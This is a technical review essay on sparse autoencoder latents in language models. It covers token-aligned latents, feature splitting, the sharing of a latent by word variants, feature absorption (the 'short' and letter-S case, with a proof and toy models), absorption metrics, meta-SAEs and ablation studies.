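They also labelled the first 21 latents of layer 8 by hand. Nine were for single tokens, including " told", " example" and the fragment "Ste", though one of these covered both "recipe" and "recipes". Four more were for small groups of tokens, such as "weeks", "months" and "years". Nine out of 21 is 43%, which is within the range of the larger estimate, but the sample is small. In the same layer, Cho and colleagues' activation detector found one single-token latent out of 24,576. Most of the gap must come from the detector's strict thresholds.

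*Latent Terms* (Clavié, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in SAEs trained on search models, which turn documents and queries into vectors. Each SAE had a dictionary of 32,768 latents, whose frequencies roughly followed Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common word in a language occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one. Gemini 3 Pro sorted the latents by type and labelled about a third as responding to a particular word, such as "bridge", whatever its context. A human check of 500 labels agreed with all of them. The Zipf-like distribution is weaker evidence than the labels, because more than half of the latents responded to broad topics, whose frequencies may follow a similar distribution.

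### What a wider dictionary changes

If training gives latents to features in order of frequency, a dictionary's width determines how rare a word can be and still have its own latent. Rarer words have to share one. A narrow dictionary might have one latent that fires on " snake", " lizard" and " turtle" and reconstructs only what their activations have in common. A wider dictionary may have separate latents for snakes and lizards, and a still wider one may have a latent for the word "snake" alone. In this process, called feature splitting, several specific latents replace one general latent as the dictionary grows.

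Dooms and Wilhelm measured the effect in dictionaries of different widths for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They ran every token in the vocabulary through the model on its own and counted how many tokens strongly activated each latent. The smallest dictionaries had too few latents to represent individual tokens or small groups of them. Medium ones had latents that each represented several tokens, and the largest had latents for specific tokens. Words that shared a latent tended to have similar meanings, which makes sense because a single direction approximates similar activations with less error than dissimilar ones.

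Cho and colleagues report the same trend with a much stricter definition. In GPT-2, single-token latents rose from 0.8% in dictionaries 4 times as wide as the activation vector to 1.48% in dictionaries 32 times as wide. Like their other GPT-2 figures, these percentages are probably the total count across all layers divided by the dictionary width of one layer. If so, the narrow dictionaries had about 25 such latents in total and the wide ones 364, so an eightfold increase in width produced nearly 15 times as many. Their comparison of widths for Gemma-2-2B can't confirm this, because it uses the decoder detector, which never selects more than 1% of a layer's latents.

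A comment by one of the authors under the forum version seems to suggest the opposite. In narrower dictionaries, up to 66% of the latents resembled the typical activation of some token, compared with about 25% in a dictionary 64 times as wide as the activation vector. But these figures include any latent with a cosine similarity of 0.4 or more to a token's vector, and a latent shared by " snake", " lizard" and " turtle" could easily meet that threshold. The wider dictionaries also had more dead latents, which never fire and so lower the percentage. And a quarter of the widest dictionary is about 12,000 latents, which may well be more than the narrower dictionaries had in total.

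The share of token-aligned latents should eventually fall as dictionaries grow, under any definition of the term, because a language model's vocabulary is fixed. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, and Google's largest public dictionaries have about a million latents. One latent per token would fill only a quarter of such a dictionary, and much less if the variants of a word shared a latent. The remaining latents can represent a word in particular contexts. Dooms and Wilhelm mention a latent for "the" in mathematical text, which is still tied to one token but also carries information about the subject matter.

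### Why variants share a latent

Frequency explains why a word gets a latent but not why " snake" and "Snake" get the same one. Most common words have several such forms. Land and Meister (2026), in *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, examined cl100k, an OpenAI vocabulary from 2022. It stores 3,784 of the 10,000 most frequent English words as whole tokens, in an average of 4.2 forms each. For 771 of them, it has all six forms: lower case, title case and capitals, each with and without a leading space. Each form has its own embedding, which the model learns only from that form's occurrences.

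The embeddings become similar because the forms occur in similar contexts. *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling* (Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) isolated this effect by giving every token in a vocabulary an exact duplicate and choosing between the two at random throughout the training text. The duplicates started with unrelated random embeddings, but training on similar contexts raised their average cosine similarity to about 0.8, and higher for frequent tokens. After further training on language tasks with only one copy of each token, the model did equally well on the other copy.

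Natural variants were less alike, with an average similarity of about 0.4. They aren't fully interchangeable, since "Now" tends to begin a sentence, and "he" without a space is often part of a word like "breathe". Merging them into one token hurt the model about as much as removing 5% to 10% of its training data. But most of the harm disappeared when the model also received a learned vector marking the type of variant, such as one shared by all capitalised words.

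Larger models seem to have a similar structure. *Vocab Diet* (Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz, 2025) shows that many inflected, derived and capitalised forms amount to the embedding of a base word plus a standard offset. Adding one vector to "walk" gives "walked", and adding another gives "Walk". *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) found that certain attention heads in Llama-2-7B extract a word's surface form and others extract its meaning. In the part of the activation that holds surface form, "coding" minus "code" plus "dance" gives "dancing".

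This geometry lets one latent capture most of what close variants of a word share. In GPT-2, Dooms and Wilhelm put the similarity between close variants such as "cat" and "Cat" at 0.5 to 0.8. If two vectors of equal length have a cosine similarity of c, a single direction midway between them captures (1 + c)/2 of the squared length of each, which is 75% at a similarity of 0.5 and 90% at 0.8. A second latent could capture only the remaining 10% to 25%, and training may lower the loss more by giving that latent to a word that has none. A latent for capital letters would also be more useful than a second latent for one word, because its direction applies to thousands of words. Consistent with this, Dooms and Wilhelm find that most latents for single tokens also cover the close variants.

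Some variants of a word are split into several tokens. Land and Meister count 5,178 words in cl100k that are one token with a leading space and several without it, or the reverse. For example, "together" can be a single token after a space and "to" plus "gether" elsewhere. A latent can activate on both forms only if the model has combined the pieces by the layer the SAE is trained on.

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced how Llama-2-7B does this. They split words that the vocabulary stores whole, then compared the activation at the last piece with the activation for the intact word. In layer 1, the model's second layer, attention heads carry a weak signal from the first piece to the last. The layer's feed-forward network then combines it with the last piece's embedding. The result can closely match the activation for the intact word. Near the end of the model,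 "po" plus "or" had a cosine similarity of 0.91 with "poor". The process can also fail, as with "err" plus "or", which reached only 0.48 with "error".

Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in twelve models, always within roughly the first third of the layers. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) uses the combined vectors to add whole words to a model's vocabulary without retraining the model, which is possible only if these vectors work much like ordinary word embeddings. A latent for "together" could therefore also fire on "gether" after these early layers, but not at the very start of the model, before the pieces have been combined.

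An SAE has no access to a token's spelling, so it can merge two forms of a word only if the language model has already made their activations similar. Frequency may explain why a dictionary has a latent for "snake", but the latent covers every form of the word because the model represents those forms similarly.

### The shortage of latents for the commonest words

Dooms and Wilhelm expect the most common words to be the most likely to have latents, which would follow if frequency drives the process. But Cho and colleagues found that single-token latents in layer 0 of GPT-2 mostly belong to words of medium frequency, ranked between 1,000 and 10,000, a range they call a "Goldilocks zone". In their explanation, rare words have to share latents, while very common words don't need their own because the model can represent them through context and combinations of other features.

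The part about common words is hard to accept for layer 0. The GPT-2 dictionaries take as input the residual stream at the start of each layer. At the start of layer 0, the stream contains only the token's embedding and a vector for its position, so it has no information about context.

Much of the puzzle comes from the choice of comparison. Cho and colleagues compared single-token latents with the other latents in the layer, but the frequency account's predictions are about tokens. The table converts the reported percentages into approximate counts, assuming the percentages cover all 24,576 latents in the layer, and assigns each latent to the token on which it fires most strongly.

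| Frequency rank of token | Tokens in this range | Single-token latents | Single-token latents per 1,000 tokens | Other latents | All latents per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 1,000 | 19 | 19 | 4,900 | 5.0 |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 9,000 | 220 | 24 | 6,500 | 0.7 |
| Above 10,000 | 40,257 | 92 | 2 | 12,800 | 0.3 |

The thousand most common tokens have few single-token latents mainly because there are only a thousand of them. Per token, they have almost as many as the middle group and about eight times as many as rare tokens. Cho and colleagues also show that the latents are not spread evenly across the vocabulary or in proportion to word frequency, but the frequency account doesn't predict either pattern. The simplest version of that account gives each common word one latent, however common it is. One latent for each of the 24,576 most common tokens would put only 4% of latents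 in the top thousand, compared with the observed 5.7%.

The last column fits the frequency account even better. The most common tokens have about five latents each, far more than any other group, although the detector classifies almost none of these latents as single-token. Some must fail because of the detector's rules. These exclude punctuation marks and word endings, which are both among the most common tokens, and would also reject a latent that responds equally to " the" and " The".

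Very common words may also actually take up several latents each. In the simple model a word is either present or absent, but Michaud and colleagues also consider features that vary internally, for which extra latents keep improving the reconstruction. If the loss from a feature falls as n^(−β) when it has n latents, the best number of latents is proportional to p^(1/(1+β)). With β = 1, a feature that is 100 times as common as another would get 10 times as many latents. In one of their simulations, with a single feature of this kind, a dictionary of 100 million latents represented only 3 million features because the most common one took up nearly all the remaining latents.

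Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way, but their evidence is mostly against it. When they let an artificial feature vary in strength, which they consider more realistic, their SAEs stopped at about two latents per dimension of the feature. They also searched Gemma Scope for groups of latents with nearly parallel directions, which would suggest that one feature was taking up many latents. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 such latents, but in the dictionary they examined closely, the nearest neighbour of each one was dead. Many of the latents that did fire responded to single digits and letters, which makes them token-aligned, and Michaud and colleagues could not firmly explain them.

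The detector's rules and the choice of comparison are therefore the more likely reasons for the apparent shortage. A more direct test would be to take the thousand most common tokens in layer 0 and list every latent that fires on each one, along with the other tokens that activate that latent. If " the" has one strong latent that it shares only with " The" and "the", the frequency explanation holds as it is. If it has five latents that respond to different positions or to different groups of small words, then its frequency has led to more latents for it, but no single latent of its own.

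## How a word's latent absorbs more general features

A latent that fires on only one word can add more than that word's identity to the reconstruction. In September 2024, Chanin and colleagues described a latent for "short" that also supplies the information that the word starts with S. The latent that normally supplies this information does not fire on the token " short". They named this effect feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general feature and the general latent fails to fire where it should.

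### The word "short" and the letter S

Spelling suits this kind of study because a word's first letter is easy to check and Gemma-2-2B is good at naming it. Chanin and colleagues gave the model prompts that listed a few words with their first letters and ended with a new word, such as "dog", so that the correct next token was "D". They recorded the residual stream at the new word and trained a linear probe for each letter. The probe is a simple classifier that finds the direction in activation space that best separates words starting with that letter from other words. For each letter, they then looked for the latent whose encoder weights were closest to the probe's direction.

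In a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3, with a width of about 16,000 and an L0 of 59, the best match for S was latent 6510. It detects S words with an F1 score of 0.81, where a perfect detector scores 1. The F1 score combines precision and recall, which Bricken and colleagues call specificity and sensitivity. In every Gemma Scope dictionary in the study, latents of this kind did worse than the probes.

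Latent 6510 fires on most S words but not on " short", although the probe classifies that token correctly and the model can name its first letter. Latent 1085 fires instead. It is a token-aligned latent for "short", "SHORT" and other forms of the word. Its decoder direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510, which must therefore be about 0.6. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly. (The comparison is presumably with latent 6510 on other S words, since it is silent on this one.)

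These two ratios cancel. If all decoder directions have the same length, the amount a latent adds along the probe direction is its activation times its cosine with the probe. If latent 6510 fires at 10 on a typical S word, it adds 10 × 0.6 = 6. Latent 1085 would fire at 50 on " short" and add 50 × 0.12 = 6, so the reconstruction of " short" contains about as much "starts with S" as the reconstruction of a typical S word.

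Two ablations show that the model uses this component. In the first, Chanin and colleagues set each latent to zero in turn at the token " short" and measured the model's score for "S" minus its average score for the other 25 letters. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back in so that the ablation was the only change. Removing latent 1085 lowered the difference by more than 6, while the effects of all other latents were well below 0.5. In the second, they subtracted the part of latent 1085 that lies along the probe direction and ablated only the remainder, and the effect disappeared. The S component therefore accounts for the latent's effect on the model's answer, although it makes up only 1.4% of the squared length of the decoder direction (a cosine of 0.12).

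A further experiment tested whether editing latents could change which first letter the model gives for a word. It set the main latent for the true first letter to zero and the main latent for another letter to its usual value. This often worked with the best dictionaries for layers 7 to 9, but the averages included some words on which the edit worked completely and others on which it had no effect. Absorption could explain some of the failures, because setting a latent to zero does nothing if it was already zero.

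### Why sparsity rewards absorption

The features "short" and "starts with S" form a hierarchy, because "starts with S" is present whenever "short" is, but not the other way round. Chanin and colleagues prove that when features form a hierarchy like this, an SAE can lower its sparsity loss through absorption without worsening reconstruction.

Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "short", at right angles to each other and both of length 1. The activation is f₁ on an ordinary S word and f₁ + f₂ on " short". The proof considers two latents whose weights depend on a number δ between 0 and 1:

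latent 1: encoder f₁ − δf₂, decoder f₁

latent 2: encoder f₂, decoder f₂ + δf₁

At δ = 0, each latent represents one feature. At δ = 1, the second latent has fully absorbed "starts with S".

On an ordinary S word, latent 1 fires at 1 and latent 2 does not fire, so the reconstruction is correctly f₁. On " short", latent 1 fires at 1 − δ and latent 2 fires at 1. The reconstruction is (1 − δ)f₁ + f₂ + δf₁, which equals f₁ + f₂ for any δ, so absorption adds no reconstruction error.

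The equations also show how a latent for "starts with S" can fail to fire on a single S word. Its encoder includes a negative amount of the "short" direction, which cancels out the "starts with S" component of " short". Its decoder doesn't include the "short" direction, so the latent adds only "starts with S" when it fires. This is possible only because an SAE's encoder and decoder have separate weights.

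The sparsity loss does change with δ. Suppose that 5% of activations contain both features and 20% contain only "starts with S". The average total activation of the two latents is then

0.05 × (2 − δ) + 0.20 × 1

which falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption.

Part of this saving comes from a loophole. The decoder direction f₂ + f₁ has a length of √2, about 1.41, and a longer decoder direction lets a latent add the same amount with a smaller activation. As Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, an SAE could shrink this penalty as far as it liked by lengthening its decoder directions, so researchers hold them to unit length. The proof leaves out this constraint. With it, latent 2 must fire at √(1 + δ²) instead of 1 to add the same vector, and the average becomes

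0.05 × (1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)) + 0.20

| Absorption δ | Penalty in the proof | Penalty with unit-length decoder directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.281 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.271 |

The correction makes the drop in the penalty about 40% smaller, but the penalty still falls at every step because √(1 + δ²) always grows more slowly than δ. The proof's conclusion therefore still holds.

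The argument also assumes that the model represents "short" and "starts with S" as two separate directions, which is part of what researchers want to find out. It compares only solutions of one form, so it doesn't show that training would arrive at absorption.

### Toy models

Chanin and colleagues built artificial activations from four known features, each with its own direction in a 50-dimensional space, and trained an SAE with four latents on them. One feature was present 25% of the time and the other three 5% of the time each. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. The researchers then made the second feature occur only when the first was also present, while keeping its frequency at 5%. After training on this data, the first feature's latent did not activate when the second feature was present, and the second latent's decoder direction became the sum of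 both features' directions. The SAE still recovered the other two features perfectly. Since nothing else had changed, the co-occurrence must have caused the absorption.

Real features probably vary in strength, so the next version let the strength of the general feature vary around 1. With both features at full strength, the specific latent fired at 1.27 and the general latent, which had previously been silent, fired at 0.22. The paper calls this partial absorption. These values fit the unit-length formula with δ = 0.78, since √(1 + 0.78²) is 1.27 and 1 − 0.78 is 0.22. When the general feature's strength fell to 0.90, the general latent dropped to 0.12, and at 0.75 it was silent. So the specific latent always adds the general feature at a strength of about 0.78, and the general latent adds whatever is missing. It can't subtract any excess, because a latent's activation can't be negative.

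Absorption also occurred in another version with an imperfect hierarchy, where the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. When both were present, the general latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1, so the specific latent had absorbed about a third of the general feature. As a result, the reconstruction contained some of the general feature even when only the specific one was present, and this error presumably limits how much absorption is worthwhile.

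Absorption can occur without an explicit sparsity penalty. Chanin and colleagues also found clear absorption in a BatchTopK SAE, which instead limits the average number of latents per activation, in this case to two. They trained it on 12 artificial features. The general feature was present 40% of the time, the specific feature accompanied it 60% of that time, and the other ten each occurred 15% of the time. An average of 2.14 features were therefore present per activation, slightly over the limit, but absorption reduces the average number of latents needed to 1.90. The experiment shows that a tight limit leads to absorption, but it doesn't test a generous one.

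### The absorption rate

In a real language model nobody knows the true features, so Chanin and colleagues use the first-letter probes as a substitute. Their absorption rate for a letter is

number of absorbed words / number of words that the probe correctly assigns to the letter

The method for counting absorbed words first identifies the main latents for the letter. There may be more than one, because a general latent can split harmlessly. In one layer 0 dictionary, for example, latent 7112 fires on words that start with a lower-case "l" and latent 7657 on words that start with a capital "L". The method therefore keeps adding latents to a classifier as long as each new one raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.

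It then collects the words that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of the main latents. If a letter has more than 200 of these words, it takes a random sample of 200. For each word, it uses a fast approximation of ablation to estimate how much each active latent contributes to the correct answer. The word counts as absorbed if the most important latent has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than that of the second most important latent. Suppose the probe correctly identifies 1,000 S words and 150 of them activate none of the main latents. If 60 of those 150 meet both conditions, the absorption rate is 60 out of 1,000, or 6%.

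The cosine threshold is a weak test on its own. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, about one random direction in nine would have a cosine above 0.025 with the probe. The paper describes the threshold as a quick way to discard obviously irrelevant latents, and the absorbing latents it found typically had cosines between 0.05 and 0.15. The required lead of 1.0 is much stricter, and according to the paper, any value from 0.5 to 3.0 would work as well.

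The method covers only layers 0 to 17 of the model's 26. By about layer 18, attention heads have copied the first letter from the word to the position where the model gives its answer. After that, changing the activation at the word has almost no effect on the answer, so an ablation can't detect absorption in later layers even if it occurs there.

Even within those layers, the rate is probably too low. It misses words for which two or more latents share the absorbed feature, because no single latent then clearly stands out. It also misses all partial absorption, because it requires the main latents to be inactive. In the toy models, partial absorption appeared as soon as the general feature varied in strength, so the rate could be missing many such cases.

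Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) adapted the metric for *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for SAEs. Their version works at every layer and counts partial absorption and absorption by several latents at once. It measures how much each latent contributes along the probe direction, without running an ablation. It covers more cases but provides weaker evidence, because a latent can contribute to a direction that the model doesn't use.

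### Sparsity and width

In the Gemma Scope dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues found more absorption at lower L0 and at greater width, with no clear pattern across layers. They also found absorption in SAEs they trained on the small models Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and in every other SAE they tested.

Karvonen and colleagues saw both trends in a more controlled comparison, for which they trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs. As width grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption worsened for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, which train a series of nested dictionaries. Raising L0 reduced absorption. They trained every SAE on the same amount of data, so some of the effect of width could come from the wider ones being less fully trained.

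Both trends make sense if token-aligned latents do much of the absorbing. At a lower L0, fewer latents can be active at once, so keeping the general latent off matters more. A wider dictionary has room for separate latents for more words, and each can absorb whatever general features its word always has. If a dictionary is too narrow to have a latent for "short", a latent shared by several words could absorb "starts with S", but it might then add that feature to words that start with other letters.

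Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained SAEs with 24,576 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2 and measured absorption in two ways. Full absorption counts only cases where the main latents don't fire, as in the original metric. Mean absorption also counts cases where they fire but supply too little of the letter's direction.

| SAE type | Measure | L0 = 60 | L0 = 120 | L0 = 240 |
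|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | full | 22.0% | 22.8% | 17.8% |
| TopK | mean | 11.6% | 21.7% | 23.1% |
| BatchTopK | full | 14.8% | 21.4% | 28.1% |
| BatchTopK | mean | 9.1% | 25.3% | 32.4% |

Absorption falls as L0 rises only in the first row, and only at higher L0 values. This trend is clearer at the study's two other widths, where full absorption in TopK SAEs falls from 17.0% to 11.1% in narrower dictionaries and from 25.5% to 16.0% in wider ones. For BatchTopK, both measures rise.

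The choice of model may be one reason. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption and other tests based on labelled concepts behaved quite differently in Pythia-160M, which is about the size of GPT-2 Small, than in Gemma-2-2B. They suggest that small models represent properties such as spelling less robustly. The mean measure also affects token-aligned latents because it counts an absorbing latent only if its cosine with the probe is at least 0.1. Latent 1085, at 0.12, would only just qualify, and many of the absorbing latents in Gemma would not. This may be why mean absorption is lower than full absorption at an L0 of 60, even though the mean measure is broader and should give the higher figure.

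It is also unclear how reliable small differences in these scores are. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), an audit of six SAEBench evaluations, which did not include absorption, found that only 7 of 34 metric settings could distinguish differences between SAE variants from chance variation between training runs. The trend with width in Gemma-2-2B is fairly secure because it appeared in two separate sets of SAEs, but the effect of L0 seems to depend on the model, the type of SAE and the measure.

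### Absorption beyond spelling

Joseph Bloom, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, argued that absorption could in principle occur wherever features are related in the same way, and that it is probably just easiest to find in token-aligned latents. He was responding to a point similar to the objection that first letters are an odd case. Few people care whether a latent detects S words, and spelling is tied to tokens by definition, so it's no surprise that token-aligned latents absorb it. Bloom mentioned a latent for "assistance" that also fired weakly on "help" and had absorbed both "starts with A" and "starts with H". He added that absorption by more general latents was rarer in their data.

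At the time, the evidence for absorption outside spelling was mostly theoretical. Dalili and Mahdavi have since tested ten families of related concepts in GPT-2, each with 4 to 16 members. They trained a probe to recognise any member of a family, then checked whether the family's main latents fired on all of them. At an L0 of 60, full absorption averaged 27.1% for TopK SAEs and 30.0% for BatchTopK SAEs. For first letters, the rates for the same types of SAE were 22.0% and 14.8%. The results show that absorption also affects meaning, but the figures for families vary too much between training runs to show that meaning is more prone to it than spelling.

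Dalili and Mahdavi favour a different explanation for such gaps, which is that some features need more than one dimension. The names of the months, for example, lie on a ring in the activations of Mistral-7B, a larger model. No single direction can represent a ring well, so an SAE covers it with several latents, each responsible for a few months. On this account, when a "month" latent does not activate on "July", a more specific latent may not have absorbed a general feature, because the model never had a single direction for "month". The original account fits first letters better, since one probe direction works for nearly all words that start with a given letter.

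*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) challenges the idea that absorption reflects a hierarchy of concepts by comparing the sets of tokens on which latents fire. If an absorbing latent represented a special case of the main latent's concept, it should fire on a subset of the main latent's tokens. None of the 7,067 absorbing latents examined in 31 SAEs did. The paper concludes that absorption is an overlap between two concepts, neither of which contains the other.

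This result follows almost directly from the definition. The study counts a latent as absorbing if it carries the letter's direction in place of the main latents on at least three tokens. If the main latent doesn't fire on those tokens, the absorbing latent's tokens can't all be among the main latent's tokens. The original account predicts the same thing. "Short" implies "starts with S", but after full absorption the latents for these two features never fire together, so the latents no longer reflect the hierarchy between the features. A more useful finding is that one main latent for S failed to fire on 682 test tokens where a latent for "st" fired. The "st" latent covers many words, so a latent doesn't have to be token-aligned to absorb a letter.

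The word "absorption" can also mean nearly the opposite. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use it for a dictionary in which "apple", "banana" and "pear" lose their own latents and share one for fruit. In their model, k members of a family are present at once, and the direction of each is v + αr, where the whole family shares v and r is specific to the member. An SAE pays λ for every active latent, plus the squared reconstruction error. Separate latents for the members cost λk and leave no error. A single family latent costs λ and leaves an error of α²k, so it is cheaper when

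λ > α²k / (k − 1)

In tests on artificial activations, the switch occurred within 15% of the predicted value in all 30 settings.

A token position holds only one word, so k in the formula is normally 1. The word's own latent then gives a loss of λ, compared with λ + α² for the family latent alone and 2λ for the family latent plus another for whatever is specific to the word. The word's own latent therefore always gives the lowest loss, provided the dictionary has room for it. Its direction, v + αr, includes the family direction, which is what Chanin and colleagues mean by absorption. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition differs from the earlier one, so figures from the two lines of work aren't comparable.

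### What a latent for "snake" may carry

Judging by the case of "short", a token-aligned latent for "snake" may also carry the word's first letter, and perhaps "reptile", though this is an inference and not a measurement. The toy models suggest that the latent would absorb some of these properties more fully than others. Every form of "snake" starts with S, so the latent can absorb the first letter fully. But "snake" in "snake oil" doesn't refer to a reptile, so if the activation reflects this, the latent should absorb "reptile" only in part. It should not absorb "starts with a capital letter" at all if it fires equally on "snake" and "Snake".

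The label on such a latent would be accurate but incomplete. "Mentions of snakes" describes when the latent fires, which depends on the encoder, and omits the features absorbed into the decoder. The list of promoted tokens might not reveal them either. In latent 1085, the S component makes up so little of the decoder direction that forms of "short" would probably dominate the list. Finding absorbed features would require suspecting them in advance and comparing the decoder direction with a probe for each one.

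The labels of general latents would be more seriously misleading. Someone who used a "reptile" latent to find texts about reptiles might miss those containing " snake", one of the most common words for a reptile. Chanin and colleagues describe such exceptions as seemingly arbitrary, but under the frequency account, common words are the most likely to have their own latents, so a general latent should tend to fail on the most common examples of its concept. Bloom says that rarer words sometimes show absorption too, and the relationship with frequency still needs a proper test.

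Researchers can look for absorbed features without guessing them first by decomposing the latents themselves. In August 2024, shortly before the absorption paper, Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues proposed this in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*. A meta-SAE learns to reconstruct another SAE's decoder directions instead of a model's activations. Its units, called meta-latents, are therefore components that many ordinary latents share. In the later paper by Leask and colleagues, a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents describes each of the 49,152 latents in a GPT-2 dictionary using about four meta-latents.

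The best-known example is a latent for Albert Einstein. Its meta-latents represent scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A latent for rugby breaks down into sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words that start with R, among others. Both decompositions include the word's first letter as well as its meaning, as one would expect if these latents had absorbed first-letter features. Some components are less obviously related to the word. The latent for the Android operating system includes one for Californian cities, perhaps because many technology companies are based there.

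Leask and colleagues tested the decompositions by giving GPT-4o mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asking it to pick the latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so the components are informative. But the meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Some of the remaining variance may be specific to each latent, such as whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

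The paper also argues that sparsity can bundle features that don't form a hierarchy. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes independently. A narrow dictionary can use six latents, one for each colour and shape, with two active at a time. A wider one can use nine latents, one for each combination, so that a blue square needs only one active latent. Neither "blue" nor "square" implies the other, so the proof for "short" doesn't cover this case. A latent for one word could likewise combine properties that merely tend to occur together in that word's activations.

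Meta-latents may not be the model's basic features either. They are trained under the same pressure towards sparsity as ordinary SAE latents, and they closely resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar one from a smaller ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly worse. "Starts with E" may be a simpler unit than "Einstein", but we can't tell from the meta-SAE whether it is a single feature or another combination of features.

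## What happens when a token-aligned latent is removed

Ablating the latent for "short" changed the model's answer about the word's first letter. Cho and colleagues ablated about 23,000 token-aligned latents and found that removing one usually lowers the model's score for its token. The drop is reliable but mostly very small, and the test is better suited to latents that predict a word than to latents that detect one.

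### The experiment

The study used latents from the decoder detector, which selects those whose decoder direction lies close to one token's embedding. Where such a latent fired with strength f, the experiment replaced the activation a with

a − f·w

where w is the latent's decoder direction. Everything else in the activation stayed the same, including whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. The remaining layers then ran as usual, and the result was

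Δlogit = z_ablated(t) − z_clean(t)

where t is the latent's own token and z(t) is the logit the model gives it as the next token. Cho and colleagues averaged this over every position where the latent fired in 4,096 passages of 128 tokens, and left out latents that fired fewer than five times.

The change in the aligned token's logit is a strange measure for a latent that detects a word. In "The snake slid under the porch", a snake latent fires on " snake", so removing it there and measuring the logit for " snake" as the next token in effect tests whether the model has become less likely to write "The snake snake". The measure makes much more sense for a latent that predicts its token, such as the one that fires on "et" and promotes "al". Removing that latent at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B lowered the logit for "al" by 0.38 in the Gemma Scope dictionary and by 2.72 in a BatchTopK dictionary. A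 drop of 2.72 divides the odds of "al" by about 15.

Each token-aligned latent had several controls, usually five. These were other latents from the same dictionary with an average activation within a factor of two of its own, and the experiment measured them at the same positions and on the same token. The median change for controls was at most 0.0012 in every set of dictionaries, which rules out that any removal of this size would lower the score. This is a weak test, however, because a latent chosen at random has nothing to do with " snake".

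For each layer, a Mann-Whitney test ranked all the changes together and checked whether those for token-aligned latents tended to be lower. Testing 208 layers at the usual 5% threshold would produce about ten false positives, so the study applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which keeps the expected share of false positives among the significant results below 5%.

### How large the effect is

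The drop was significant in 178 of the 208 layers. The table shows how these divide among the seven sets of dictionaries that cover a whole model. It also lists the median change and recovery, a second measure explained later in this section.

| Model | Dictionaries | Layers with a significant drop | Median logit change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 70.6% |
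| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 62.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 90.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 68.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 95.5% |

Of the 30 layers without a significant drop, 24 are in Gemma-3-1B. An eighth test, on layer 0 of GPT-2 alone, also found a significant drop.

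The question in the paper's title is whether these latents are "causally necessary". The medians suggest that most are not, in the ordinary sense of "necessary". If a model gives " snake" a 1% chance of coming next, a change of −0.0024 lowers that to 0.998%. The median change in Llama would lower it to about 0.69%, a much more noticeable drop. The Mann-Whitney test uses only the order of the changes, so a tiny but consistent difference can be highly significant, especially when the controls have almost no effect.

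The averages are larger in magnitude than the medians because a minority of latents have strong effects. In the last quarter of Gemma-2-2B's layers, the average change in the Gemma Scope dictionaries is −0.262. Differences in activation strength don't explain the result, because token-aligned latents still lower the score more than their controls do among the quarter of Gemma-2-2B latents that fire most weakly.

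### The problem of shared embeddings

The detector chose latents that point towards their token's embedding, and this may be enough to produce the drop. If the later layers passed the change on unaltered, the logit would change by roughly

Δlogit ≈ −f (w · u) / s

where u is the vector the model uses to score the token and s is the factor by which the model's final normalisation step divides the activation. In a model that uses one matrix for both input and output, u is the same embedding that the detector compared with w. The product w · u is then positive for every latent in the study, so the formula gives a drop whether or not the model makes any use of the direction.

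GPT-2 and Gemma 2 use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Gemma-3-1B does too, since *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) reports that the Gemma family shares the matrix at every size. Llama-3.1-8B has two separate matrices. The DeepSeek model has the same dimensions as Llama-3.1-8B and is most likely the version built from it, so it should also have two.

The formula depends heavily on whether a model uses the same matrix for its input and output token vectors. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared each token's input and output vectors in two models with separate matrices, and found average cosines of 0.012 and −0.001. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, also found the two vectors largely orthogonal in several such models. When a model shares the matrix, Lopardo and colleagues report that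 training shapes it mainly for output. In Gemma, which shares the matrix, a latent that merely copies the embedding of " snake" therefore gets a direction well suited to predicting " snake".

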